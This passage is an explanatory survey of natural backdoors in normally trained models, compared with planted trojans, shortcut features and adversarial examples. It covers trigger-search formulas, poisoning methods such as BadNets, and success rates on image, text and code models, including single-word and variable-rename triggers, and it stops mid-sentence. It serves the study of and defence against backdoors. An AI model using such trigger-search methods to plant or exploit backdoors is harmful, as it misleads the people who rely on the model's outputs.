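# Natural backdoors and the boundary between trojans, shortcut features and adversarial examples

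## Trojans, shortcut features and adversarial examples

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden, reliable response to a cue, called the trigger. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives one particular wrong or unwanted output when the trigger is present. A backdoor is called planted, or a trojan, if someone put it there on purpose by interfering with the training data, the training process or the finished model. Trojans worry security researchers because few organisations build their models entirely by themselves. Many download a model from a public collection or pay another company to train one, and they have no easy way to inspect it.

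Models that nobody has tampered with can also respond to triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls such a response a natural backdoor. Informally, this is a weakness in an ordinarily trained model that one fixed change to the input can exploit. Natural backdoors are closely related to shortcut features and adversarial examples, which have been studied separately. A shortcut feature is a misleading correlation that a model learns from unpoisoned data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually with an optimisation program, so that a trained model gets it wrong.

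### How a model learns from labelled data

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Given a photo, it returns a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. The image classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which perform a long series of simple calculations using many adjustable numbers called weights.

Training sets the weights. In supervised learning the training algorithm works through a collection of examples, each of which comes with its right answer, the label. It runs a photo through the network, measures with a loss function how far the output falls from the label, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller. Then it does the same with the next photos, usually going through the whole collection many times. The aim is to find weights $\Theta^{*}$ that make the total loss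 over all $S$ examples as small as possible:

$$\Theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_{\Theta}(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training photo, $z_i$ its label, $F_{\Theta}$ the network with weights $\Theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. In practice training only gets near the minimum. The formula doesn't include the reason a label is right, so training can use any property of the photos that lowers the sum, whether it is the shape of a dog's head or the carpet that dogs tend to lie on.

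Developers check the result on photos they kept out of training. These are usually a random portion of the same collection, so they share its quirks.

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It writes passages by adding one piece after another. Its basic training works the same way, except that nobody has to write the labels, because the label for each stretch of text is the word that came next. Developers then usually train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. A trigger for a language model can be a phrase, and the unwanted response can be a paragraph of text or, if the model operates other software, an action.

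### Triggers, poisoning and the attack success rate

It helps to think of a trigger as a function $g$ that turns an input $x$ into a changed input $g(x)$. For a patch on a photo, Tao and colleagues write it as

$$g(x) = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \delta$$

where $\delta$ holds the pixels of the patch, $m$ is a mask with the value 1 where the patch covers the photo and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Values of $m$ between 0 and 1 make the patch partly transparent. Other triggers include a faint pattern over the whole image, a photographic filter and a word that someone drops into a sentence. In every case the right answer has to survive the change. A cat with a sticker on it is still a cat, and a model that stops calling it one has made a mistake; a trigger that painted a convincing dog over the cat would prove nothing.

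The attack success rate of a trigger is the share of inputs carrying it on which the model gives the target output. If a tester puts a patch on 1,000 cat photos and the model answers "dog" on 930 of them, the rate is 93%. The rate depends on which inputs the tester counts. Tao and colleagues separate universal attacks, which aim to move inputs of every class to the target, from label-specific attacks, which aim to move only one victim class. A high rate on cats alone does not establish a high rate on trucks. The rate should also be read alongside the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, since a broken model that answers "dog" to everything would score 100%.

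The best-known way to create a trigger response is data poisoning, in which an attacker alters part of the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call the share of the data that the attacker may alter the attack budget, and say it is typically around 1%. Within that budget, the attacker must make the trigger work on the trained model while keeping the model's performance on ordinary inputs about as good as it would have been without the poisoning, because otherwise whoever receives the model will reject it.

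A clean model, by contrast, is one trained in the ordinary way on data that nobody manipulated. "Clean" describes how the model was trained, not how it behaves, so it makes sense to speak of a backdoor in a clean model.

### How researchers usually tell the three apart

The defining feature of a trojan is tampering before the model goes into use. Planted backdoors go back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which poisoned the training data of a US traffic-sign detector with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an untampered network.

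Besides poisoning the training data, an attacker who runs the training can plant a backdoor by changing the training settings or setting the weights by hand. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed that an attacker can also plant one just by adding malicious code to the part of the training software that computes the loss. The code creates poisoned examples during training, so the attacker needs no access to the stored data or the finished model.

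After a trojan is planted, someone normally still has to put the trigger into an input, but this step isn't always necessary. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described a backdoor that makes a model classify every review containing a certain name as positive. Reviewers write the name themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to add it. A later taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025) therefore slightly overstates the requirements when it calls backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data.

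A shortcut feature can arise without an attacker. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a feature that helps a model on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ in some systematic way. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout but drops to guessing when the layout changes, because it learned position and ignored shape. Shape is the right rule only because people wanted a star detector, and nothing in the training pictures marks it as preferable to position.

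The same thing happens with real data. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a model can get most cow photos right by detecting grass, and then fail on a cow at the beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model could tell which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token that staff placed in the picture, and it relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. The labels in such a collection are all true and the correlation is real within it, but the token does not cause pneumonia.

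Adversarial examples enter after training is over. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave them their name. They took a trained classifier $f$, a photo $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce that label:

$$\min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

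An exact solution is hard to compute, but a standard optimisation program found an approximate one that was good enough, and the changes it returned were so small that people could hardly see them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". "Worst-case" means that a search selected these changes because they harm the model's performance, whereas blur and random noise are not selected this way.

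Searching for an adversarial example leaves the model's weights unchanged. Gu and colleagues distinguished their own work on this basis, describing adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". Szegedy and colleagues fitted each change to a single photo. Later researchers found universal adversarial perturbations, single fixed changes that mislead a model on most inputs, which look much more like a backdoor trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov still distinguish the two, because a backdoor attacker has to change the model first, while an attacker using a universal perturbation changes only the input.

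### One yellow square, three routes

A hypothetical example helps compare trojans, shortcut features and adversarial examples. A developer trains a classifier on 10,000 photos, with 1,000 in each of ten classes, including cats and dogs. The model does well on held-out photos, but when someone pastes a small yellow square onto photos of cats, it labels nearly all of them "dog". This behavior could have arisen in three different ways.

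In route A, someone tampered with the collection before training. They picked 100 photos, stamped a yellow square on each and set all 100 labels to "dog". If they picked at random, about ten of the photos already showed dogs and about ninety now have a false label. Every training photo with a yellow square was therefore labelled "dog". The developer's held-out photos contain no yellow squares, so the accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem. Only the person who tampered with the collection knows what the trigger is, because they chose it.

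Route B involves no tampering. Of the 1,000 dog photos, 100 come from an animal shelter that clips a square yellow tag to each dog's collar. Every label is correct, but the training data again contains 100 photos with a yellow square and the label "dog", and none with a yellow square and any other label. The accuracy test may overstate how well this model recognizes dogs, because some of the held-out photos come from the same shelter and the tag helps the model classify them correctly. Possibly nobody knows that the trigger exists.

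In route C, nobody has tampered with the training data, and none of the photos contains a yellow square. After training, someone with a copy of the model pastes a patch of random pixels onto a batch of photos. They compute how each pixel of the patch raises or lowers the probability of "dog", adjust the pixels accordingly, and repeat the process. The example stipulates that this search ends with a plain yellow square, so that all three routes lead to the same picture. A real search might not produce such a simple pattern.

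By the usual definitions, route A is a trojan, route B is a shortcut feature, and route C is a universal adversarial example. The models in routes B and C are both clean, so the term "natural backdoor" covers both routes. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks partly by the stage at which they happen. It would put route A under poisoning and route C under evasion, its term for attacks that alter the input of a finished model. The taxonomy leaves out flaws that cause failures without an attacker, so it would cover route B only once someone pasted a yellow square onto a cat photo to deceive the model.

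Someone who has only the finished model and a yellow square sees the model label a cat as "dog" whichever route produced that response. Whether these are three things or one thing with three histories matters for some purposes and not others. A person who relies on the model to count cats gets a wrong count in every case. A customer who suspects the supplier of cheating cares almost entirely about the route. An engineer repairing the model could delete 100 bad photos in route A, would be throwing away 100 good ones in route B, and has nothing to delete in route C. The distinction also matters to researchers who deliberately plant backdoors to create a stand-in for a model that has acquired a hidden goal without anyone intending it. Their experiments are informative only if a planted response resembles an unplanted one in the respects under study.

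## What counts as a natural backdoor

A classifier that calls a cat "dog" because of a small yellow square is an easy case. The change is small, it works almost every time, and anyone can still see that the cat is a cat. Harder cases need a definition, and *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed one. The paper is the published version of *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. It replaces "natural" with "inherent" but keeps the definition.

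### Four conditions

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor vulnerability by four properties of a model $f$ and a trigger $g$. Functionality means that the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, so its average loss stays below a small threshold $\eta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),\,y)\big] \le \eta$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ as they normally occur. The condition rules out a model that answers "dog" to every input.

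Exploitability means that the trigger moves an input to the target label $y_t$. Uniformity means that the same trigger does this for most inputs of the victim class $y_v$. One formula covers both:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_v)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(g(x)),\,y_t)\big] \le \tau$$

The loss now measures how far the model's answer is from the wrong label, so a small value means the attack works. The attacker has to choose $g$ first, and that same $g$ then has to work on cats in general, whereas Szegedy and colleagues fitted each change to one photo. For an attack on all classes at once, the average is over inputs from every class.

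Human perception stability means that people would classify the changed input as they did before. To write this down, Tao and colleagues imagine a function $f^{(h)}$ that returns the label a person would give:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f^{(h)}(g(x)),\,f^{(h)}(x))\big] \le \gamma$$

A model has a backdoor vulnerability if all of this holds for some trigger. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a model is free of backdoors, since a better search might succeed. In one set of downloaded models, existing scanners found at most 65 natural backdoors, while a new search method found 315.

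### Replacing the human judge with a distance

Nobody can write a program for $f^{(h)}$, so Tao and colleagues also give a practical version of the definition. It drops the human judge and requires instead that the changed input stay close to the original:

$$\phi\big(h(g(x)),\,h(x)\big) \le \beta$$

Here $h$ maps an input into a regulation space, $\phi$ is a distance in that space, and $\beta$ is a small limit on that distance. For a patch, the regulation space is the pixels of the photo and the distance is the number of pixels that change. A patch on 1% of a photo will rarely hide the object. Counting pixels doesn't work for photographic filters, because a sepia filter changes almost every pixel but a dog in the photo still looks like a dog. For filters, the distance is instead the difference in style, measured by the mean and spread of the pixel values or of the numbers inside a network.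 For a faint pattern over the whole image, the distance is the largest change to any pixel.

This version leads directly to a search program. The program gives the trigger adjustable numbers $\theta$ and looks for the values that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_v)}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(g_\theta(x)),\,y_t) + \lambda k\left(\frac{\phi(h(g_\theta(x)),\,h(x))}{\beta}\right)^{b}\right]$$

with constants $\lambda$, $k$ and $b$. The left-hand term rewards triggers that work. The right-hand term penalises large changes, and because $b$ is greater than 1 the penalty rises steeply as the change approaches and passes the limit.

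Tao and colleagues chose $\beta$ based on the planted attacks. They counted a natural trigger as valid if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same kind. This makes natural and planted triggers comparable, but it does not show that people would ignore a change of that size, because the inventor of a planted attack may have chosen a very large trigger.

A small change to a text can also change its meaning. Tao and colleagues measure a text trigger by its number of words, so inserting "not" counts as a distance of one even though it can reverse the meaning of a review. In a clean model for rating film reviews, they found that the single word "tomatoes" made the model misclassify 90% of the test reviews in two collections. "Tomatoes" expresses no opinion, so this is clearly a mistake. Another trigger, "compelling refreshing refreshing", makes the model classify negative reviews as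 positive. A person who read the whole review would probably still call it negative, but these are words of praise, and the model is supposed to count praise as evidence of a good review. Both triggers pass the distance test, but "tomatoes" is a much better example of a backdoor.

### Origin plays no part in the definition

None of these formulas depends on how the model got its weights. Tao and colleagues consider origin only after finding vulnerabilities, when they sort them into injected and inherent ones. Two models with identical weights therefore have identical backdoor vulnerabilities, even if an attacker planted them in one model and they arose by accident in the other. The yellow square counts as a backdoor vulnerability whichever of the three ways it arose, provided it works on most cats.

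Tao and colleagues model this on software security. Security analysts call a flaw in a program a vulnerability whether it comes from a malicious programmer or an honest mistake, because an intruder can exploit either. They look for flaws before the program goes into use, without waiting for proof of sabotage. Tao and colleagues likewise compare finding the trigger function $g$ to finding the faulty statement in a program.

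The comparison fits attacks well, since an attacker needs only a copy of the model and a few sample inputs. It fits repair less well, because a programmer can check a faulty line of code against what the program was supposed to do and correct it, while a neural network has no such line. In the case of the dogs with yellow collar tags, training did exactly what the developer set it up to do.

### Visible patches and triggers that vary with the input

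Tao and colleagues allow a trigger to be visible as long as people still give the photo the same label. This requirement, perception stability, is weaker than the usual one for adversarial examples, which is that people shouldn't notice the change at all. One of Tao and colleagues' natural triggers is a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the photo. It made the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation photos in ImageNet, a large public image collection, to one class.

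Changes that differ from one input to the next are harder to classify. According to Tao and colleagues, uniformity separates backdoors from adversarial attacks that compute a new perturbation for every input. However, the result of the function $g$ can depend on the photo, and Tao and colleagues do count "dynamic" triggers as backdoors, although a fixed function computes a different pattern and position for each photo. A program that runs the search of Szegedy and colleagues afresh on every photo is also a fixed function from photos to changed photos. It succeeds on nearly all photos, and people hardly see the changes. Under a literal reading of the formulas, almost every targeted adversarial attack would therefore be a backdoor.

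The paper's experiments avoid this result, although its formulas don't. For dynamic triggers on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes, the paper fits the trigger function on 5,000 images and then measures it on the test set. A sensible reading of uniformity is that the attacker must be able to fix the trigger function before seeing the input, and that the function may not use the model again afterwards. This reading includes the dynamic triggers but excludes a fresh search for every photo.

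### Half of another picture

The most doubtful case in the study has the highest success rate. Tao and colleagues describe a planted "composite" attack in which an attacker trains a model to answer "cat" when an airplane and a car appear in the same picture. The picture contains no cat, so the answer is clearly wrong.

To look for a natural counterpart, Tao and colleagues fixed the mask so that the trigger replaces exactly half of the photo. Across 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, these triggers worked 99.95% of the time on average, the best result of the eleven kinds of image trigger they tried. This didn't surprise them, since half an image from another class is very likely to change the model's prediction. In their printed example, the left half of the trigger resembles part of an airplane.

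Such a picture may no longer mean the same thing. Suppose the target label is "airplane", the left half of the picture shows part of an airplane and the right half shows part of a cat. A person who had to choose a single word might choose either, so the imaginary human $f^{(h)}$ has no settled answer, and "airplane" is not clearly a mistake. The picture passes the practical test only because the planted attack also covers half of the image, which set the size limit at 50%.

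Retraining a model to resist natural patch triggers cut the success rate of patches from 94.99% to 26.93%, but half-images still succeeded 100% of the time. The paper suggests that half-images may not rely on the low-level features that the retraining removes, because the attack mixes two ordinary pictures. If so, the model is probably recognising a real object in the pasted half, as a classifier should. The 99.95% figure is therefore poor evidence that clean models have backdoors. A fairer test would use a target class that appears in neither half, as the planted attack does.

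### How often a trigger has to work

Every classifier makes mistakes, and some of them will happen to land on the target label. The definition separates these from a backdoor by the threshold $\tau$, which limits the average loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label in question. Whenever the model fails to choose the target, it gives the target a probability of at most one half, so that input contributes a loss of at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. An average loss of $\tau$ therefore guarantees an attack success rate of at least

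$$1 - \frac{\tau}{\ln 2}$$

A threshold of $\tau = 0.07$, for example, guarantees a success rate of about 90%, but Tao and colleagues don't give a value for $\tau$ or a minimum success rate.

Their verdicts on particular triggers show how loosely the category is defined. WaNet is a planted attack that slightly warps an image. Its natural counterpart succeeded 31.50% of the time on average in the CIFAR-10 models, and they conclude that clean models have no backdoors of this type. "Input-aware" triggers, small patterns whose shape and place vary with the photo, averaged 57.73%, which they call reasonable. But the ranges overlap on individual models, with warping reaching 46.38% on one and input-aware triggers only 37.46% on another. When the attack only had to cause misclassification of images from one class, the averages in the 2022 version were almost the same, at 44.50% for warping and 46.99%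 for input-aware triggers.

Even 31.50% is well above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, but better baselines would be how often the model gives the target label to the same photos without the trigger, and how often it does so after an arbitrary change of the same size. A patch over a cat's face will cause some errors whatever is printed on it. If random patches make the model label 5% of cats as dogs and one particular patch raises that to 60%, the model is responding to that patch in particular.

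How far the success rate must exceed the baseline depends on the use. A 30% rate may be enough for an intruder who can try a face-recognition lock repeatedly, but someone who gets only one attempt needs a higher one. Probably no single threshold separates ordinary errors from backdoors, and a count of natural backdoors is hard to interpret without their success rates.

### Whether a trojan needs a culprit

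The word "trojan" also implies that someone meant to manipulate the model. Nobody intended the misleading correlations that a clean model learns, and they may go unused by attackers for years, so some researchers prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan". The choice of word affects how one judges a backdoor scanner. Suppose a scanner flags a clean model because a sticker can fool it. That is a false alarm for a customer who suspects the supplier of cheating, but a correct warning for a customer who wants to know whether the model is safe.

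Tao and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit natural backdoors just as effectively as injected ones, so defenders face the same failure either way. Exploiting a natural backdoor still involves intent, but only later, when someone searches for a trigger and sticks it on, for example, a stop sign.

The objection holds for "trojan", which describes what somebody did, and it has some force against "backdoor" too. In ordinary computer security, a backdoor is usually a secret entrance that somebody built, while "vulnerability" also covers accidents, so the authors' own comparison with software favours their longer term, "backdoor vulnerability". But the reply is right that a model's behaviour matters more than how that behaviour arose when deciding whether the model is safe to use. "Natural backdoor" is a tolerable compromise as long as nobody takes it to mean that someone planted the backdoor.

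### Other meanings of "natural" and "semantic"

Some researchers use "natural" for backdoors that are planted. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, wanted to study triggers that are real objects in a scene. An earlier set of about 3,000 such pictures in ten classes had taken months to collect, so they looked for objects that already appear together in public image collections. Their program counts how often each pair of objects appears in the same photo. It then picks an object that appears alongside many others, such as jeans, and a group of classes that often appear with it but seldom with one another, such as guitars, scarves and motorcycles.

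The data is correct until the next step, when a person creates the backdoor by changing labels. If every photo of a table with a pencil on it is relabeled "chair", a model trained on these photos learns to treat the pencil as a trigger. Wenger and colleagues call the relabeled data a "natural backdoor dataset". The photos are natural, but the model learns its response to the trigger from the false labels, so it has a trojan.

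In work on text, "natural" can refer to style. Lichao Sun's natural triggers are fluently worded phrases that an attacker plants in the training data. TrojanLM, one of the planted attacks that Tao and colleagues catalogue, hides its trigger words in a plausible sentence, such as "window" and "turn" in "This is a good window to turn things around". For images, the title of the paper that introduced a planted attack imitating reflections in glass calls it "a natural backdoor attack". In all these cases the trigger looks natural, but an attacker deliberately trained the model to respond to it.

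A "semantic" backdoor is a planted response to a feature that inputs already contain, like the name in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's reviews. It is called semantic because the trigger has a meaning of its own. Natural backdoors can also have such triggers, like the metal token in the hospital X-rays, which nobody intended the pneumonia classifier to rely on.

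## How common natural backdoors are and what causes them

How common natural backdoors appear to be depends on how large a trigger may be, how often it has to work and how thoroughly someone searches for it. Tao and colleagues found at least one in every clean model they searched, and many of the triggers worked more than 80% of the time. Researchers in TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting trojans, also found triggers in clean traffic-sign classifiers, but natural triggers as small as the planted ones were clearly weaker. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report natural backdoors everywhere they looked in models that work with program code, although most of the triggers work less than 10% of the time.

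### A search of 54 downloaded models

Tao and colleagues wanted to study models that people really use, so they drew 20 at random from the 36 ImageNet classifiers on the website of PyTorch, a popular programming library, and another 20 from 32 CIFAR-10 classifiers in two public code collections. They also included 14 language models that classify text. The 2022 version of their paper gives the total as 56, but the models listed in that version add up to 54.

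Nobody can search for every possible trigger, so they used 20 known planted attacks as a guide to where to look. From each attack they kept the recipe for changing the input and dropped the poisoning. If the recipe changes pixels, the search adjusts a mask and a pattern, as in the formula for a patch. If it changes the style of a photo, the search uses

$$g_\theta(x) = \text{Decoder}\big(\text{conv}_\theta(\text{Encoder}(x))\big)$$

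The encoder is a ready-made network that turns the photo into a list of features such as colours and textures. A single adjustable layer, $\text{conv}_\theta$, mixes these features slightly, and the decoder turns the result back into a photo. In both cases the program tunes $\theta$ as described earlier, using the planted attack to set the size limit. The tuning usually needed only 100 photos for a CIFAR-10 model and 300 for an ImageNet model. Tao and colleagues then measured the finished trigger on the whole test set, so a high score means the trigger also works on photos not used in the search.

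The small patch that worked on nearly all of ImageNet's validation photos came from running this search on VGG16, a standard image classifier. Tao and colleagues compared it with a planted patch that covers 4.6% of the photo, about five times as much, and concluded that the natural backdoor is easier to exploit. The comparison slightly favors the natural backdoor, because the search is designed to keep the patch small and a person who plants a trigger may not bother to.

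For the 20 CIFAR-10 models, the average success rates of triggers meant to work on all classes were as follows.

| Planted attack that guided the search | How that attack changes a photo | Average success in clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | Replaces half of it with half of another picture | 99.95% |
| Invisible | Hides a short code in it as faint noise | 95.53% |
| DFST | Gives it the look of sunrise | 89.78% |
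| Patch | Covers a small area with a fixed pattern | 88.31% |
| Blend | Lays a partly transparent pattern over it | 86.39% |
| Dynamic | Adds a patch whose pattern and place vary | 83.58% |
| Reflection | Adds a second picture, as if reflected in glass | 79.72% |
| SIG | Adds faint stripes | 68.65% |
| Filter | Applies an Instagram filter | 67.99% |
| Input-aware | Changes a few pixels, differently in each photo | 57.73% |
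| WaNet | Warps it slightly | 31.50% |

Apart from the half-images, which are doubtful for the reasons given earlier, five kinds of trigger average above 80%. These averages are somewhat inflated because Tao and colleagues tried five or six target labels on each model and reported the best result. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can also choose the easiest label, but one who needs a stop sign to be classified as a speed-limit sign can't.

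Tao and colleagues say warping fails because such twists of lines don't occur in the real world, so models never learn to respond to them. This isn't convincing, because patches of random-looking pixels don't occur there either, and they work very well. Warping may instead fail because it can only move existing colours around, which leaves the search much less to adjust.

They also tried a change that none of the 20 planted attacks uses. A sum of waves can reproduce any image, with long waves for broad areas of light and dark and short ones for fine detail. By slightly changing the strength of each wave, the search found triggers that moved an average of 89.40% of inputs to a single label across the same 20 models. On the photo, the pattern looks like raindrops or ripples on water. Clean models can therefore fail in ways that the planted attacks don't cover. The count of 315 is neither an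 upper limit on the natural backdoors in these models nor a rate, because trying more kinds of trigger or more target labels would have produced a larger number.

All 14 language models had triggers too. Ten of them rate film reviews and four sort news stories into four topics. The search could insert words into a text but not rephrase it, and most of the triggers it found were ten words or fewer and worked on more than 80% of test texts. For one review model, a single word worked on 84.78% of texts. Three others needed four words to pass 94%. "Tomatoes" is one of these triggers. Review models have only two possible answers, so any mistake produces the target label, which makes these rates less striking than the same rates among ten classes. The news models, with four classes, still exceeded 90% with two to six words.

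### Evidence that the data is to blame

Tao and colleagues think natural backdoors come mainly from the training data. They reason that if a trigger found in one model also works on another, the cause is probably something the two models share.

In the main test, they searched for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 classifiers of different designs, then tried them on five more classifiers not used in the search. They made two triggers that change pixels and two that change style. One trigger of each type had to change the predicted class of photos from all classes, and the other only had to change class 5 to class 3 (dogs to cats in the standard CIFAR-10 numbering). Most of the triggers worked more than 70% of the time on the new models. The weakest, a style trigger for all classes, still changed the predicted class of about half of the photos on three of them. All eight classifiers had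 learned from the same photos, so the result fits the idea that they picked up the same misleading features.

A second test varied the data slightly. Tao and colleagues trained three models, each on a random 80% of the training photos, and searched each one for a pixel trigger. All the triggers were mostly blue. They worked between 91.80% and 95.20% of the time on the models they came from, and between 80.90% and 96.30% of the time on the other two. Any two of the training sets would share about four fifths of their photos, so the test shows only that the triggers don't depend on a particular fifth of the data. To show that the data causes them, someone would have to change the suspected feature, for instance by removing any link between blue and the target class, then retrain the model and check whether the trigger disappears.

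The network's design also matters. Triggers found in VGG networks worked well on other VGG networks, but mostly much less well outside that family. Tao and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, a newer design that processes a photo as a sequence of small squares, and compared it with ResNet-50, an older kind of network. A trigger that made the transformer label dogs as cats worked 80.40% of the time on the transformer and 72.40% on ResNet-50. Triggers found in ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer.

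Tao and colleagues saw a reason in how the triggers looked. The one from the transformer showed features of the target class, while those from ResNet-50 looked like random pixels. This suggests that "natural backdoor" covers two different weaknesses. A trigger that resembles the target class probably exploits something in the photos that many networks learn, like the yellow collar tag of route B. Random-looking pixels that work on one family of networks but not another are closer to route C, where the search finds a weakness of the finished model. The data explains the collar tag well but the random pixels poorly, unless we also consider how the network processes images. There is also an old question of whether a network is entirely wrong to answer "cat" when the trigger looks like part of a cat.

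Finally, Tao and colleagues retrained one classifier several times, changing one setting each time, and tested the earlier triggers on each new version. Training on smaller batches of photos cut the success rates by about 20 percentage points, but they stayed at around 50% or more. The number of passes through the data, the size of the steps and a penalty on large weights made little difference. Changing the rule for adjusting weights or the schedule for the size of the steps weakened some triggers. They infer that ordinary training can't remove the features behind natural backdoors. But they tested only the earlier triggers, and a model that resists those may have new ones that a fresh search would find, so the experiment doesn't show which settings produce fewer backdoors overall.

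### Patches on artificial traffic signs

In each round of TrojAI, teams had to tell clean models from poisoned ones. If the clean models had triggers as effective as the planted ones, scoring against the official answers would have been unfair to any team whose scanner flagged those models. Researchers in the programme therefore attacked the Round 11 models, which classified traffic signs, with their own patches.

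A program made the pictures in this round by placing a sign on a background scene and adding effects such as rain and fog. The planted triggers were either polygons on the sign or filters over the whole picture. The researchers imitated the polygons with patches on the sign or in the top right corner of the picture, in three sizes each. For every model and patch type, they ran the search five times, each with a randomly chosen class of sign as the victim. The patch had to survive the weather effects, which makes the test harder than pasting pixels onto a finished photo.

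The success of corner patches depended heavily on their size. Patches 48 pixels wide, in a picture 256 pixels wide, worked consistently well. They cover only 3.5% of the picture, but the researchers thought this was large enough for the model to treat the patch as the main sign. At 16 pixels, or 0.4% of the picture, the typical success rate fell below 20%, though a few patches still did well on some models. Small patches on the sign itself, which match the planted polygons and cover 5% to 15% of the sign, worked better than small patches in the corner.

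Clean and poisoned models gave broadly similar results, except that small and medium patches on the sign sometimes had unusually high success rates on poisoned models because the search had found the planted trojan. Among small patches that worked more than 80% of the time on poisoned models, when the planted trigger also attacked the victim class, 73% produced the same wrong label as the trigger, and most of those also looked like it. Excluding these cases, the difference disappeared, and no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time. The planted triggers worked close to 100% of the time.

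The researchers also ran a comparison that is missing from Tao and colleagues' figures. They replaced the optimised patch with a black patch, random noise or an unfamiliar traffic sign. In the corner, black patches and noise had no effect at any size. On the sign, small patches of noise or unfamiliar signs almost never reached 10%, while small black patches occasionally did better. The optimised patch always did best. This suggests that the clean models respond to its particular pattern as well as to the sign being covered.

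The researchers concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the programme's scores, which is reasonable for this round. Their other conclusion, that planted triggers are in effect a separate class of attack, goes too far. TrojAI's organisers had designed their planted triggers to be almost perfectly reliable, so part of the gap between 80% and 100% reflects how the triggers were selected. A carelessly made trojan that worked 75% of the time would still be a trojan, but judged by its success rate alone it would look natural.

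### Variable names in code

Chen and colleagues extended the study of natural backdoors to models that read program code. They used six models and four tasks: deciding whether code has a defect, finding code that matches a query, describing code in a sentence, and repairing code. Combining models, tasks and target outputs gave 44 scenarios.

The trigger is a new name for a variable or function. Renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what the program does. Chen and colleagues found triggers with a form of trigger inversion, which means searching for an input change that sends many inputs to one output. The search starts with a made-up name of several parts, estimates which replacements for each part would push the model towards the target output, tries the promising ones and keeps the best. In one example, renaming `device_id` to `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` made the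 model CodeBERT classify defective code as free of defects. In another, renaming `id` to `jupyter_eid` made the model StarCoder describe a function that closes an item as one that opens a project.

Success rates varied widely by model and task. In defect detection, the triggers worked between 62.30% and 73.82% of the time on UniXcoder, between 18.12% and 57.18% on CodeBERT, and between 2.84% and 9.94% on CodeT5. Two planted attacks reached nearly 100% on all three models in the same task. The triggers' success rates were 0.98% to 22.43% when the models had to write a description and 1.21% to 9.07% when they had to make repairs. Code search was measured by the average position of the altered code in the list of results. The triggers moved it to between 24% and 32% of the way down the list, and retraining the models against the triggers moved it back to about 49%.

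Chen and colleagues call natural backdoors prevalent based on these figures, but they set no minimum success rate. Of the 38 scenarios with a success rate, 30 are below 10%. At a rate of 1.21%, the name change nearly always fails, and calling that a backdoor makes the term meaningless. The high rates are questionable for a different reason, the low accuracy of the models. UniXcoder was right about defects only 65.6% of the time and CodeBERT 61.3%, where guessing would give about half. The definition by Tao and colleagues requires a model that is accurate on ordinary inputs, and these barely qualify. If a model is unsure about most programs, its predictions are probably easy to change.

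The study also found that, in CodeBERT's later layers, a planted trigger moved the model's internal representation of a program far from its usual place. The average distance in the last layer was 7.82, compared with 2.82 for natural triggers. Programs with the planted trigger formed a separate cluster, while those with a natural trigger stayed mixed with ordinary code. Chen and colleagues think this makes natural backdoors harder to notice. But on this model the planted trigger worked almost every time and the natural ones less than half the time, so the smaller average shift may just reflect weaker triggers.

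On causes, Chen and colleagues have one piece of evidence that Tao and colleagues don't: they took the triggers apart. For each word $t$ in the training code they computed the share $x_t$ of its appearances that went with the target output, and compared that share with the average $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ over all words:

$$z = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

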